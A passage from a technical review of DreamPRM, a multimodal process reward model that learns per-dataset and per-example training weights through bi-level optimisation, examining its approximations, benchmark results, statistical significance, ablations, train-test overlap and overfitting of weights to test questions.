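| Charts | FigureQA, ChartQA, MapQA, DVQA |
| Science | M3CoT, ScienceQA, AI2D |
| Commonsense | CLEVR-Math, IconQA, InfographicsVQA |

Each dataset supplied about 1,000 examples, for a total of about 15,000. Equal weights would therefore give geometry a third of the training. Cao and colleagues concentrated their sampling of continuations on questions that the policy model answered correctly only some of the time, because they considered further sampling on the rest a waste of computation. This filter removes many of the most trivial questions, so the domain weights only have to account for the remaining differences between domains.

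The meta set has about 1,000 questions from MMMU, a benchmark that covers 30 academic subjects and includes images such as maps, sheet music and chemical structures. The choice of meta set matters a great deal because the method has no other definition of good data. A dataset can get a low weight because its labels are poor or because it teaches something that MMMU doesn't test. For the same reason, Cao and colleagues recommend a new meta set when the PRM will check a different policy model. To use DreamPRM with o4-mini, for example, they advise building the meta set from solutions that o4-mini wrote.

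The PRM started from Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, and every domain weight started at 1. Cao and colleagues updated the domain weights once every five training steps, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the PRM and 0.01 for the domain weights. The run of 10,000 iterations took about 10 hours on two Nvidia A100 processors. This is little computation by 2025 standards, although training requires at least 80 gigabytes of GPU memory, according to the project's code repository.

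The repository also sets the default batch size to 1, so each training step uses an example from just one dataset. Five steps can therefore provide evidence about at most five of the 15 weights. This makes a single weight update very noisy, and only the trend over many updates is informative.

The paper applies weight decay, a small pull towards zero, to the domain weights, while the repository's default applies it only to the PRM. This difference should have little effect, since decay at the stated rate would shrink a weight by less than 10% over 10,000 updates.

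### Looking only a few steps ahead

After ten rounds, the worked example had almost the right φ but the wrong weights. Domain 1 had about 21 times the weight of domain 2, when the correct ratio is 5 to 1. Training a fresh model to completion with those weights would give a φ of 1.86, well above the target of 1.5. The one-step rule had cut domain 2's weight too much because this brought φ to 1.5 sooner. With further rounds, the weights would settle at the correct values of about 2.0 and 0.4.

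*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) found a severe form of this problem in methods that choose learning rates automatically. Even when these methods looked 100 steps ahead, they chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. A small learning rate reduces random fluctuations in directions where the loss is steep, which lowers the loss at once. It also slows progress in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but this harm only becomes visible much later. In the paper's simplified model, choosing the best learning rate for the next step alone was optimal if the gradients had no noise, or if the curvature and noise were the same in every direction, but neither condition is realistic for a neural network.

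DreamPRM adjusts its domain weights based on their effect over only five training steps. This short horizon could favour datasets that bring quick improvements over datasets that teach something slower to learn. Wu and colleagues found such a bias in tuning learning rates and momentum, but they did not test data weights.

The problem is probably milder in DreamPRM, because the PRM's learning rate is very low. AdamW, the optimiser that Cao and colleagues used, typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so a parameter would move by about 0.005 at most over 10,000 steps. If the PRM changes slowly, so do the gradients, and a dataset that helps now will probably still help a few hundred steps later. The weights can also recover from early mistakes, as they do in the worked example. Cao and colleagues report that the weights moved apart quickly and stabilised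 about halfway through training. The stabilisation is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because the training schedule halves the weights' learning rate after 5,000 steps, which would slow their changes anyway.

The number of steps is also only one part of the approximation. With five training steps, a simple estimate of the derivative adds up the domain's gradients along the way:

∂M/∂αₖ ≈ −β₁ ∇M(φ₅) · (gₖ(φ₀) + gₖ(φ₁) + … + gₖ(φ₄)),

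where φ₀ to φ₅ are the parameters before the first step and after each of the five. The exact derivative also includes the effect of each step on the gradients of later steps. That requires second derivatives, which are expensive to compute for a model with billions of parameters.

DreamPRM uses Betty, a software library that offers several ways to approximate the derivative. One of them, the method of finite differences, avoids second derivatives altogether. The program moves the PRM's parameters a tiny distance ε along the meta gradient v, then the same distance in the opposite direction, and compares the domain's loss at the two points:

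v · gₖ ≈ [Lₖ(φ + εv) − Lₖ(φ − εv)] / 2ε.

In the worked example, v is −1.4. With ε = 0.01, domain 1's loss is 2.0281 at one point and 1.9721 at the other. Dividing the difference, 0.056, by 2ε = 0.02 gives 2.8, which matches (−1.4) × (−2).

Choe, Neiswanger and colleagues (2022), in *Betty*, compared these approximations by training Meta-Weight-Net on a set of small photographs in which the most common class had 200 times as many images as the rarest:

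| Approximation | Training steps per weight update | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the training step | 1 | 72.0% | 36 min |
| Conjugate gradient | 1 | 66.2% | 67 min |
| Neumann series | 1 | 66.5% | 67 min |
| Finite differences | 1 | 75.5% | 29 min |
| Finite differences | 5 | 76.6% | 66 min |

Going from one step to five raised accuracy by 1.1 points here, and by about two points on two less imbalanced versions of the data. The five-step run took more than twice as long, so part of the gain could come from the classifier getting more training. The choice of approximation changed accuracy by up to nine points. Cao and colleagues state the number of steps but not the approximation, so anyone trying to reproduce DreamPRM from the paper alone would lack the setting that mattered more in this comparison. However, the comparison used small image classifiers,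 and the ranking could be different for a PRM.

### Raising all the weights together

Doubling every weight doubles the total training loss for every φ, so the φ with the lowest loss stays the same. If the upper level evaluated only fully trained PRMs, only the ratios between the weights would matter.

The overall size of the weights matters when the upper level accounts for only a few steps of PRM training. With plain gradient descent, doubling every weight has exactly the same effect as doubling the PRM's learning rate. The upper level can therefore reduce the meta loss by speeding up training, without identifying which data are better. In the first round of the worked example, the total weight rose from 2 to 2.14. An exact calculation at equal weights would have raised one weight and lowered the other by the same amount.

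Ren and colleagues scaled their weights to sum to one partly because the method might otherwise change the effective learning rate. *DoGE* also includes this scaling. If the weights in the worked example had to sum to 2, they would be 1.20 and 0.80 after the first round. Neither DreamPRM's published equations nor the settings listed in its repository include such a step.

AdamW makes the problem less serious because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If all the losses grow by the same factor, the gradients and their averages grow by that factor too, and it cancels out. A sudden change in the overall size of the domain weights would affect training only until the averages adjusted. Differences between the domains' weights still affect training, because the running average covers examples from all domains.

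The final weights are therefore best read as ratios. Cao and colleagues report 1.49 for M3CoT and 0.55 for AI2D, so an error on M3CoT counted 2.7 times as much as an equal error on AI2D. A developer could rule out any remaining effect on training speed by comparing DreamPRM with a PRM trained with equal weights at several learning rates.

Without limits on the weights, training could also become unstable. The update rule adds to a weight or subtracts from it, so a weight can fall below zero. The PRM would then train to increase its errors on that dataset. Ren and colleagues ruled out negative weights because such weights tend to make training unstable. The multiplicative updates in *DoGE* can't produce negative weights. The 15 weights used by Cao and colleagues never came close to zero. Cao and Xie later gave every example its own weight and found that a straightforward version often diverged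 or oscillated. They then kept the weights within fixed bounds, among other changes.

### Do weights matter if the network can fit all the data?

In the worked example, the two domains share one parameter, φ, and no value of φ minimizes both losses, so the result of training depends on the weights. If the model instead had two parameters, with domain losses (φ₁ − 2)²/2 and (φ₂ + 1)²/2, training to completion would give φ₁ = 2 and φ₂ = −1 for any positive weights. The weights would affect only how fast each parameter reaches its final value.

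A large neural network may resemble this second case. If it has enough parameters to match every training label, it can bring the loss on every domain close to zero, which leaves no trade-off between domains for the weights to control. In 2019, Byrd and Lipton raised this objection to weighting examples in deep learning, based on experiments in which the effect of the weights faded as training went on. Zhai and colleagues later developed the theory for a broad class of reweighting methods.

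The objection concerns networks that train until they fit their training examples, but DreamPRM's training is short. Its PRM probably has enough capacity to memorise its data, since it has two billion parameters and only about 15,000 training examples. With the repository's default batch size, however, 10,000 training steps would cover about two-thirds of the examples once. If training instead runs for 10,000 iterations of five steps each, it would cover each example about three times. The low learning rate also limits how much the PRM can memorise. The weights therefore still influence which patterns the PRM learns first, and training stops before it learns the others equally well.

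This defence implies that DreamPRM's weights may help only when training is limited, and that the benefit might shrink with many more passes over the same data. However, because labels are noisy, two similar steps can have soft labels of 0.4 and 0.6. A PRM that generalises will predict something in between, so the two examples still pull its prediction in different directions until it starts to memorise them individually. Training PRMs for one, three and ten passes, with learned weights and with equal weights, would show whether the benefit fades.

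### Final answers at the upper level

The meta label r records only whether a solution reached the right answer, so the upper level uses outcome supervision even though the method's purpose is to judge steps. The first umbrella solution, which swaps the April and May bars but still arrives at a difference of 15, would have r = 1. The PRM lowers the meta loss by giving this solution a high score, and a dataset gains weight if training on it raises that score.

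The final answers in the meta set control only the 15 domain weights, while the PRM's own parameters are learned from step labels. The upper level can therefore raise the weights of datasets that tend to help in predicting final answers, but it can't train the PRM to approve one particular misreading. Many of those datasets presumably also help the PRM recognise sound steps.

However, the Monte Carlo labels at the lower level also depend on final answers, so neither level penalises a misreading that doesn't affect the answer, and changing the weights can't add such a penalty. The weights could still favour datasets in which misreadings usually lead to wrong answers, but this would lower the meta loss only to the extent that it improved the prediction of final answers.

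A different meta set could address this, because the weight update can be derived for any meta loss with a gradient. A developer could have people label the steps of the meta solutions and define M as the squared error between the PRM's scores and those labels. Datasets would then gain weight for teaching the PRM to recognise sound steps, including accurate descriptions of the image. With five steps per solution, 1,000 solutions would need 5,000 labels. Based on the speed and pay of the annotators Wang and colleagues used for VisualProcessBench, this would take about seven person-days and cost about 270 dollars. Experts in MMMU's subjects would charge more, but labelling the meta set would still cost far less than labelling the whole training set by hand.

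## How much did domain weights add in the DreamPRM experiments?

Cao and colleagues tested DreamPRM on five benchmarks. WeMath, MathVista and MathVision focus on mathematics with images, while MM-Vet and MMStar ask more general questions. The policy model was InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with extra training in reasoning. The methods that choose among solutions had eight per question to pick from. Accuracy in per cent was as follows, with the mean of the five scores in the last column:

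| Method | WeMath | MathVista | MathVision | MM-Vet | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution (pass@1) | 51.7 | 65.4 | 20.4 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 50.5 |
| Self-correction | 54.0 | 63.8 | 21.6 | 54.9 | 59.7 | 50.8 |
| ORM | 56.9 | 65.3 | 20.5 | 55.9 | 60.1 | 51.7 |
| Self-consistency | 56.4 | 67.1 | 20.7 | 57.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 |
| Unweighted PRM | 54.2 | 67.2 | 20.6 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 52.3 |
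| PRM with s1 selection | 57.1 | 65.8 | 20.2 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 52.7 |
| PRM with CaR selection | 54.7 | 67.5 | 21.0 | 60.6 | 61.1 | 53.0 |
| DreamPRM | 57.4 | 68.9 | 22.1 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 54.4 |

In self-correction, the policy model reviews and revises its own answer. The s1 and CaR rows show results for PRMs trained on data filtered by fixed rules. s1 selects solutions for difficulty, quality and diversity, while CaR clusters the questions and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

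DreamPRM's average is 4.0 points above pass@1. Voting alone adds 1.8 points, and the unweighted PRM adds only 0.1 more. The learned domain weights add the remaining 2.1, so the PRM would have been hardly worth training without them. Filtering the data with CaR improves on the unweighted PRM by 0.6 points, but DreamPRM's average is still 1.4 points higher than CaR's.

The unweighted PRM is a weak baseline, scoring 2.2 points below voting on WeMath. VisualPRM, which was trained on about 400,000 solutions compared with the unweighted PRM's roughly 15,000 examples, beat voting by 2.4 points in its own tests. Weights may matter less for a PRM trained on that much data, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

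### Is the lead larger than chance would produce?

MathVista is the easiest benchmark to check. Lu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *MathVista*, split their questions into a public subset of 1,000, named testmini, and a set of 5,141 with hidden answers. Cao and colleagues used testmini. If its questions are a random sample of the questions a user might ask, DreamPRM's score of 68.9% has a standard error of

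√(0.689 × 0.311 / 1,000) = 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two scores from separate sets of 1,000 questions would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. DreamPRM's lead over the unweighted PRM is 1.7 points, so by this calculation it could easily be chance.

But this calculation is too pessimistic, because both PRMs answered the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, and an easy one raises both. The comparison depends only on the questions where one PRM picked a right answer and the other a wrong one. Let b be the number that only DreamPRM got right, c the number that only the unweighted PRM got right, and n the number of questions. The lead is (b − c) / n, with a standard error of

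√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

The lead of 1.7 points means that b − c = 17. How convincing that is depends on how often the two PRMs disagreed:

| Only DreamPRM right (b) | Only unweighted PRM right (c) | Standard error of the lead | Chance of a gap this large between equally good PRMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 10 | 0.6 points | about 1% |
| 37 | 20 | 0.8 points | about 3% |
| 57 | 40 | 1.0 points | about 10% |
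| 87 | 70 | 1.3 points | about 20% |

Cao and colleagues published only totals, so b and c are unknown. A list of the questions each PRM got right would reveal both without new experiments. Scores on the hidden-answer set would also help, because that set is large enough to cut the standard error of a single score to about 0.65 points.

DreamPRM came first on all five benchmarks among the seven methods that select or revise answers, which is stronger evidence than its lead on any one of them. If the methods were equally good and the benchmarks independent, a given method would come first on all five about once in 17,000 times (7⁵). Luck in the choice of questions is therefore a poor explanation for all five first places.

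Luck in training is harder to rule out. Training runs that differ only in random seed produce different PRMs, and a lucky run could raise the scores on all five benchmarks. Cao and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. Developers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, which would raise its scores on every benchmark too.

### The ablations

An ablation removes one component of a system to see how much it contributes. Cao and colleagues ran three:

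| Version | WeMath | MathVista | MathVision | MM-Vet | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamPRM | 57.4 | 68.9 | 22.1 | 61.4 | 62.3 | 54.4 |
| Without the aggregation loss | 56.3 | 66.1 | 20.1 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 52.4 |
| Without bi-level optimisation | 55.0 | 65.4 | 19.9 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 52.1 |
| Without the five-step prompt | 54.6 | 65.7 | 20.3 | 57.5 | 61.6 | 51.9 |

The aggregation loss is the upper-level (meta) loss, computed from the combined step scores. Without it, DreamPRM still learns domain weights, but its average falls to 52.4%, almost the same as the unweighted PRM's 52.3%. Taken at face value, this means learning weights helps only with the right upper-level objective.

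The five-step prompt mattered about as much as the weights. Removing it cost 2.5 points on average, and removing bi-level optimisation cost 2.3.

The scores of the version without bi-level optimisation are puzzling. With no upper level to adjust the weights, it should be a PRM trained with equal weights, much like the unweighted PRM in the main results. Yet the two score differently on every benchmark. The ablated version is 1.8 points lower on MathVista and 1.9 lower on MMStar, but 2.3 higher on MM-Vet. Its scores on MathVista (65.4%) and MMStar (58.9%) also exactly match pass@1, so the PRM gave no gain on those two benchmarks.

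Cao and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two set-ups may differ in some unstated way, or someone may have copied the pass@1 figures into the wrong row. If the two sets of scores come from separate runs of the same set-up, they give a rough idea of how much training runs vary. The scores differ by 1.5 points on a typical benchmark, which is as large as DreamPRM's lead over the unweighted PRM on MathVision and MMStar. Their averages differ by only 0.3 points, and DreamPRM's average is at least two points higher than either. The average gain would then be more trustworthy than the gain on any one benchmark, but two runs are too few to measure the variation.

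### Do the weights track the quality of the data?

M3CoT and FigureQA (questions about charts) ended with the highest weights, about 1.5. AI2D got the lowest, 0.55, and IconQA (questions about abstract diagrams) got less than 0.8. Cao and colleagues conclude that the weights separate challenging, informative datasets from simple or noisy ones.

Outside evidence only partly supports this reading. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MMStar, tested language models on benchmark questions without the images. In AI2D, 46.2% of the questions were answered correctly by at least six of eight language models, so its low weight makes sense. But the share for ScienceQA was higher, at 57.2%, and Cao and colleagues don't name it among the datasets with low weights. FigureQA's high weight is also surprising. Its questions have yes-or-no answers,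 so a guess is right half the time, which makes its Monte Carlo labels less informative about whether a step is sound.

A high weight may instead mean that a dataset resembles the MMMU questions in the meta set, or that the PRM had not yet learned what the dataset teaches. Three experiments could help to separate these explanations:

- **Shuffled weights.** A developer would assign the same 15 values to the datasets at random and retrain the PRM. If the shuffled weights worked as well as the learned ones, the benefit could not come from matching weights to datasets.
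- **Repeated seeds.** If the weights track a property of the data, AI2D should come near the bottom in every run.
- **Independent ratings.** People could rate a sample of questions from each dataset for difficulty, label quality and need for the image. The weights should then correlate with the ratings across all 15 datasets, including those that Cao and colleagues did not pick out as examples.

Training a new PRM from scratch with the final weights fixed would also help. DreamPRM's weights change during training, so some of the benefit could come from the order in which the datasets gain influence.

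### Overlap between the training data and the benchmarks

Lu and colleagues assembled MathVista from 28 existing datasets and three new ones. Eleven of DreamPRM's 15 training domains are among the 28:

| Category | Also in MathVista | Not in MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | GeoS, UniGeo, Geometry3K | GeomVerse, Geo170k |
| Charts | FigureQA, ChartQA, MapQA, DVQA | none |
| Science | ScienceQA, AI2D | M3CoT |
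| Commonsense | CLEVR-Math, IconQA | InfographicsVQA |

Two datasets can draw on the same source without sharing questions. Lu and colleagues took at most 400 examples from each source, and most of the sources are much larger than that. The risk of overlap is greatest for GeoS, which has only 186 questions. DreamPRM drew about 1,000 training examples from each domain. Each example is a partial solution, so one question can supply several, and the GeoS examples could cover most of that dataset. Cao and colleagues don't report checking for shared questions.

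Even if no MathVista question appears in the training data, the PRM was trained on the same kinds of charts and diagrams that it later scored. MathVista is therefore a weak test of whether DreamPRM works on unfamiliar material. The overlap could inflate DreamPRM's lead over voting, which involves no training. It is less likely to explain the lead over the unweighted PRM, assuming that this PRM was trained on the same datasets. That lead is also smaller on MathVista than on WeMath or MM-Vet, but an advantage from overlap should be largest on MathVista.

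MMStar's 1,500 questions come from six earlier benchmarks, including MMMU. DreamPRM's meta set comes from MMMU's validation questions, so some MMStar questions may have helped to set the domain weights. The unweighted PRM didn't use the meta set, so any overlap could favour DreamPRM in the comparison.

Even a small number of domain weights can overfit to a test set. In an experiment with 20 weights, Cao and Xie tested on one half of MMMU's validation set. Accuracy was 84.8% when the weights were learned from that same half and 80.9% when they were learned from the other half. Any such effect on MMStar should be much smaller, because only some of MMStar's questions come from MMMU. Rescoring MMStar without the shared questions would show how large the effect is.

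### Stronger policy models

Cao and colleagues also used DreamPRM to choose among solutions by two OpenAI models from April 2025. MathVista accuracy rose with the number of solutions:

| Solutions per question | o4-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 71.5% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 71.8% | 65.3% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| 6 | 84.2% | 73.2% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 85.2% | 74.4% | 68.9% |

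o4-mini's 4.6-point gain is too large to explain by the choice of questions. It removed about a quarter of the model's errors and put DreamPRM at the top of the MathVista leaderboard in June 2025. It is impressive that a two-billion-parameter PRM helped a much stronger model.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the domain weights, because the comparison includes no PRM trained without them for either OpenAI model. Cao and colleagues state in their code repository that DreamPRM also beat majority voting with o4-mini. If they retrained the PRM with a meta set of o4-mini's solutions, as they advise, the result shows that the training method also works with a stronger model, but not that an existing PRM would work without retraining.

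The gains from adding solutions are also less regular than expected. If higher-scoring solutions are more often right, each added solution should on average bring a smaller gain than the one before, because it is less likely to get the highest score. With InternVL, the second solution brought no gain and the later ones brought about 0.6 points each. With GPT-4.1-mini, the last two brought the most. Random errors of about a point would be enough to produce this pattern.

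The results were less favourable to DreamPRM in September 2025, when Cao and Xie tested several selectors on MMMU's validation set with GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model. Accuracy was 80.0% with one solution, 81.4% with voting, 81.2% with DreamPRM and 80.5% with VisualPRM. DreamPRM thus had no advantage over voting, although its original meta set came from MMMU. The differences are within the margin of error, but they provide no evidence that DreamPRM's two-point lead over voting extends to this model.

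### Domain weights in other fields

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, ran several controls that the DreamPRM experiments lack. They belong to the same laboratory as Cao and colleagues, and used domain weights to train a 1.7-billion-parameter judge that compares computer programs in pairs. The training data were older programming problems in six domains, one for each combination of two websites and three difficulty levels. The meta set held newer or harder problems with solutions by stronger models. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was:

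| Training method | All problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, equal weights | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Meta set only | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Both sets pooled | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| Training set filtered to match the meta set | 82.2% | 66.9% |
| Learned domain weights | 84.7% | 71.6% |

The pooled version tests whether DreamPRM did better only because it saw about 1,000 more examples than the unweighted PRM. In this experiment, the additional examples helped only when used to learn the weights, not as ordinary training data. Fixed weights also did worse than learned ones. Average accuracy over four policy models was 56.5% when Qin and colleagues weighted each domain by the inverse of its size, and 58.0% with learned weights.

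The gain of 1.4 points over equal weights, about two problems out of 131, is statistically significant (p = 0.027) in a paired test over ten evaluation runs. But these runs only repeated the judging, with the same trained judges and the same problems. Every candidate program passed on 83 of the problems and none passed on 17, so the choice of judge could affect only the other 31. The test shows that one trained judge reliably beats the other on these problems, but it does not show whether training the judges again would give the same result.

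Repeating DreamPRM's training would be affordable. Qin and colleagues give a rental price of $2 an hour for an A100 processor. At that price, one ten-hour run on two A100s would cost about $40, and ten runs with different seeds or shuffled weights would cost about $400, plus evaluation.

Two other coding projects from the laboratory, *DreamPRM-Code* (2025) and *FunPRM* (2026), use meta-learning to correct noisy training labels instead of weighting datasets. *DreamPRM-Code* reports 80.9% on LiveCodeBench, ahead of o4-mini, but this result is evidence for label correction, not domain weights.

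Other groups also weight domains, and some do so without learning the weights. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes reward models that write out their judgments, with each domain's share of the training loss fixed in advance. Judgments are longer in some domains than in others, so equal numbers of prompts wouldn't give equal shares. The method therefore weights each token by its domain's target share divided by that domain's actual share of the tokens. If two domains should count equally but one produces 75% of the tokens, that domain's tokens get a weight of 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 and the other's get 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. This approach is simple and stable, but the developer has to know the right shares.

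Learned weights can also depend on the amount of data. In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied the text mixtures used to train language models. They found that the ranking of some domains reversed with ten times as much data, and that DoReMi's weights oscillated throughout training. Their method made training smoother by learning a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set of values. DreamPRM's weights come from about 1,000 examples per dataset, so a developer with ten times as much data should relearn them rather than reuse the published values.

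## Is it better to weight single examples, or to train on fewer?

A domain weight applies equally to every example in a dataset, even though their quality can vary widely. For example, some questions in AI2D depend on the diagram, but a model can answer one about the order of a flea's life stages without looking at it. In DreamPRM-1.5 (September 2025), Cao and Xie therefore learned a weight for every training example. A simpler option is to discard most of the data. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a PRM trained on a well-chosen tenth of the data could find wrong steps as well as one trained on all of it.

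### One weight per example

DreamPRM-1.5 comes in two versions. The weight table stores a separate number for each example. The weight network is a small neural network f that computes the number from h, the PRM's internal representation of the example:

weight = 2 × σ(f(h)).

The sigmoid σ keeps the result between 0 and 2. The table grows with the training set, while the network stays at 41 parameters. With one layer of ten hidden units, 41 parameters allow only two inputs, so the network must work from a very short summary of h. Both versions use the bi-level rule from DreamPRM. The PRM is a 1-billion-parameter model that scores steps with "+" and "-" tokens, as VisualPRM does.

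To keep training stable, Cao and Xie clipped the weights in the table to between 0 and 2, so no example could count negatively or more than double. Before adjusting any example weights, they also fine-tuned the PRM on 20,000 examples from VisualPRM's training data so that it would reliably answer with "+" or "-". On 450 questions, half of MMMU's validation set, skipping this fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.6 points with the table and 1.7 with the network, or seven to eight questions.

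The weights and the PRM also had to learn at similar speeds. In trial runs of 50,000 iterations, a table for 1,000 examples settled before the PRM had adapted to it, and the losses kept oscillating. A table for 100,000 examples hardly changed. If each iteration uses one example, a weight gets about 50 updates in the small table and fewer than one on average in the large one. A table for 10,000 examples, with about five updates per weight, worked best. The network doesn't have this problem because every example updates the same 41 parameters. It did best with 100,000 examples.

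The weights the network gave to examples were large early in training and later fell towards zero, which Cao and Xie compare to a "loss scheduler". If many weights fall together, the network is partly controlling how long the PRM learns, rather than choosing between examples. AdamW would cancel some of this effect. A useful comparison would be an unweighted PRM stopped when its meta loss was lowest.

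### Results with GPT-5-mini

The main test used the 900 validation questions of MMMU, with eight solutions per question from GPT-5-mini:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One solution (pass@1) | 80.0% |
| Self-consistency | 81.4% |
| PRM without data selection | 79.1% |
| PRM with s1 selection | 80.2% |
| VisualPRM | 80.5% |
| DreamPRM | 81.2% |
| DreamPRM-1.5, weight network | 83.6% |
| DreamPRM-1.5, weight table | 84.6% |

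The weight table beat voting by 3.2 points, or about 29 questions, a gap that would rarely arise from chance in which questions were chosen. It also brought GPT-5-mini level with the full GPT-5, which scored 84.2% with one solution per question. The PRM without data selection did worse than choosing a solution at random.

However, the meta set closely resembles the test. It comes from MMMU-Pro, which Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built from MMMU. They removed questions that text-only models could usually answer, sampled 60 from each of the 30 subjects, and dropped another 70 after experts checked whether the questions related to their images. They also wrote a harder version of the remaining 1,730 questions, with ten options each. Cao and Xie used the four-option version and excluded questions from MMMU's validation set, which left about 1,200. They had GPT-5-mini write the solutions.

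The weights therefore reflect the same kind of exam questions as the test, answered by the same model. Using such data is legitimate, but none of the baselines in the table used them more simply, for example by training an unweighted PRM on those solutions. Qin and colleagues ran a control of this kind for programs in *JURIST*, and learned domain weights still performed better.

Away from MMMU, single-example weights show no advantage over domain weights. DreamPRM and DreamPRM-1.5 have four benchmarks in common with the same policy model, InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO:

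| Method | WeMath | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 51.7 | 65.4 | 20.4 | 58.9 | 49.1 |
| DreamPRM | 57.4 | 68.9 | 22.1 | 62.3 | 52.7 |
| DreamPRM-1.5, weight table | 57.9 | 68.3 | 22.1 | 61.2 | 52.4 |
| DreamPRM-1.5, weight network | 56.2 | 69.5 | 22.3 | 62.0 | 52.5 |

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the newer method, since its PRM has half as many parameters and learned its weights from GPT-5-mini's solutions. The method did help on R-Bench-V, a quite different benchmark, where GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% with the network and four solutions per question. But Cao and Xie give no voting result there, so it is unclear how much of that gain needed a PRM.

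### How much scores vary between runs

The baselines for the smaller policy models come from single runs, although Cao and Xie list eight runs for each model in an appendix. The runs differ only in the solutions that the policy model happened to sample. For InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO, they look like this:

| Benchmark | Baseline used | Lowest and highest of eight runs | Mean of eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
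| MathVista | 65.4 | 65.4 to 67.7 | 66.2 |
| WeMath | 51.7 | 50.2 to 53.7 | 52.0 |
| MathVision | 20.4 | 19.7 to 21.2 | 20.4 |
| MMStar | 58.9 | 57.2 to 59.4 | 58.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 10.0 | 7.3 to 12.7 | 10.2 |

The MathVista baseline of 65.4% is the lowest of the eight. Measured from the mean of the eight, the weight table's gain shrinks from 2.9 points to just over two. The original DreamPRM results use the same baseline, so DreamPRM's 3.5-point gain over a single solution shrinks by the same amount.

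The errors mostly cancel out across benchmarks. The five-benchmark average baseline would rise from 41.3% to 41.5%, and for the other two policy models it would change by at most 0.3 points. The overall gains of two to four points therefore remain, but a one-point difference on a single benchmark means little. The eight runs also don't show how much results would change if someone retrained the PRM, because Cao and Xie give only one result for each PRM.

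### Tuning the weights on the test questions

In their experiment with 20 domain weights, Cao and Xie tested on half of MMMU's validation set and learned the weights from either the other half or the test half itself. They ran the second version, which they call a sanity check, to see how much room for improvement was left. They repeated the experiment with the weight table and the weight network. The PRM's own training data never included the test questions.

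| Weights | Training examples | Weights tuned on the other half | Weights tuned on the test half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 domain weights | 100,000 | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| Weight table | 1,000 | 82.4% | 88.7% |
| Weight table | 10,000 | 83.8% | 88.7% |
| Weight table | 100,000 | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| Weight network | 1,000 | 80.9% | 89.1% |
| Weight network | 10,000 | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Weight network | 100,000 | 83.6% | 85.0% |

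Tuning only 20 domain weights on the test questions gained 3.9 points, or about 18 questions out of 450. Tuning a separate weight for each of 1,000 examples gained 6.3 points.

Cao and Xie interpret these results as showing room for improvement. They argue that no test information leaks directly into the PRM, because the test questions affect only the weights. They attribute the remaining gap mainly to distribution shift, a difference in kind between the meta questions and the test questions, and say a better-matched meta set would close it.

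The experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Both halves come from the same benchmark, so if the split was random, there is no distribution shift between them. Weights that reflected only which data suit MMMU should then work about equally well on either half, so the gains must come from overfitting the weights to particular questions.

Choosing just 20 weights by looking at a test's answers can inflate a PRM's score on that test. The PRM never sees the answers, but its parameters depend on the weights. Suppose a developer trains 100 equally good PRMs with different weights, and their scores on 450 questions vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of them will score about 2.5 points above the mean without being any better on new questions. Tuning by gradient descent searches for lucky weights much more efficiently than picking the best of 100.

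The network's results are also hard to explain. Cao and Xie report that its weights stayed close to their starting values with 1,000 or 10,000 examples, yet a sanity check that tuned on the test questions raised accuracy by 8.2 and 5.1 points. They don't say whether the plotted weights come from the sanity check or the normal runs. If the weights moved as little in the sanity check, they could hardly have changed the PRM that much, and it would be worth looking in the code for another way the test answers reached the PRM.

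The headline score of 84.6% doesn't have this problem in the same form, since the validation questions weren't in its meta set. Cao and Xie also removed training examples that matched or closely resembled test questions. But for each version, they chose the best of three training set sizes by comparing accuracy on half of the validation set, then reported the final score on the whole set. If chance moves each result by about one point, the best of three equally good settings will look about 0.8 points better than it is. That could account for part of the table's 3.2-point lead over voting, but not all of it. MMMU has 11,500 questions, so a fresh test set would be easy to find.

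### Choosing a tenth of the data

Li and colleagues used a later release of the VisualPRM data, which has 565,096 solutions and 3.17 million steps from 38 sources. For each step, the data includes how many of 16 continuations succeeded. They used the same lenient hard labels as VisualPRM, trained PRMs on random subsets of the data, and tested them on the human step labels of VisualProcessBench.

The data was highly redundant. InternVL2.5-8B scored 52.3 before training, 63.3 after training on a random 5% of the data, and 65.1 after training on all of it, so the 5% sample gave 86% of the improvement. Most solutions give a PRM little contrast, since only 7.7% contain both correct and incorrect labels and only 3.6% of all steps are labeled incorrect.

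To find out which solutions teach the most, Li and colleagues compared different ways to pick a quarter of the data:

| Solutions kept | Score on VisualProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Highest success shares on steps labelled correct | 62.8 |
| Random | 63.4 |
| Lowest average success shares | 64.2 |
| Mixed correct and incorrect labels, with random solutions to fill up | 64.7 |
| Highest Balanced-Information Score | 65.5 |

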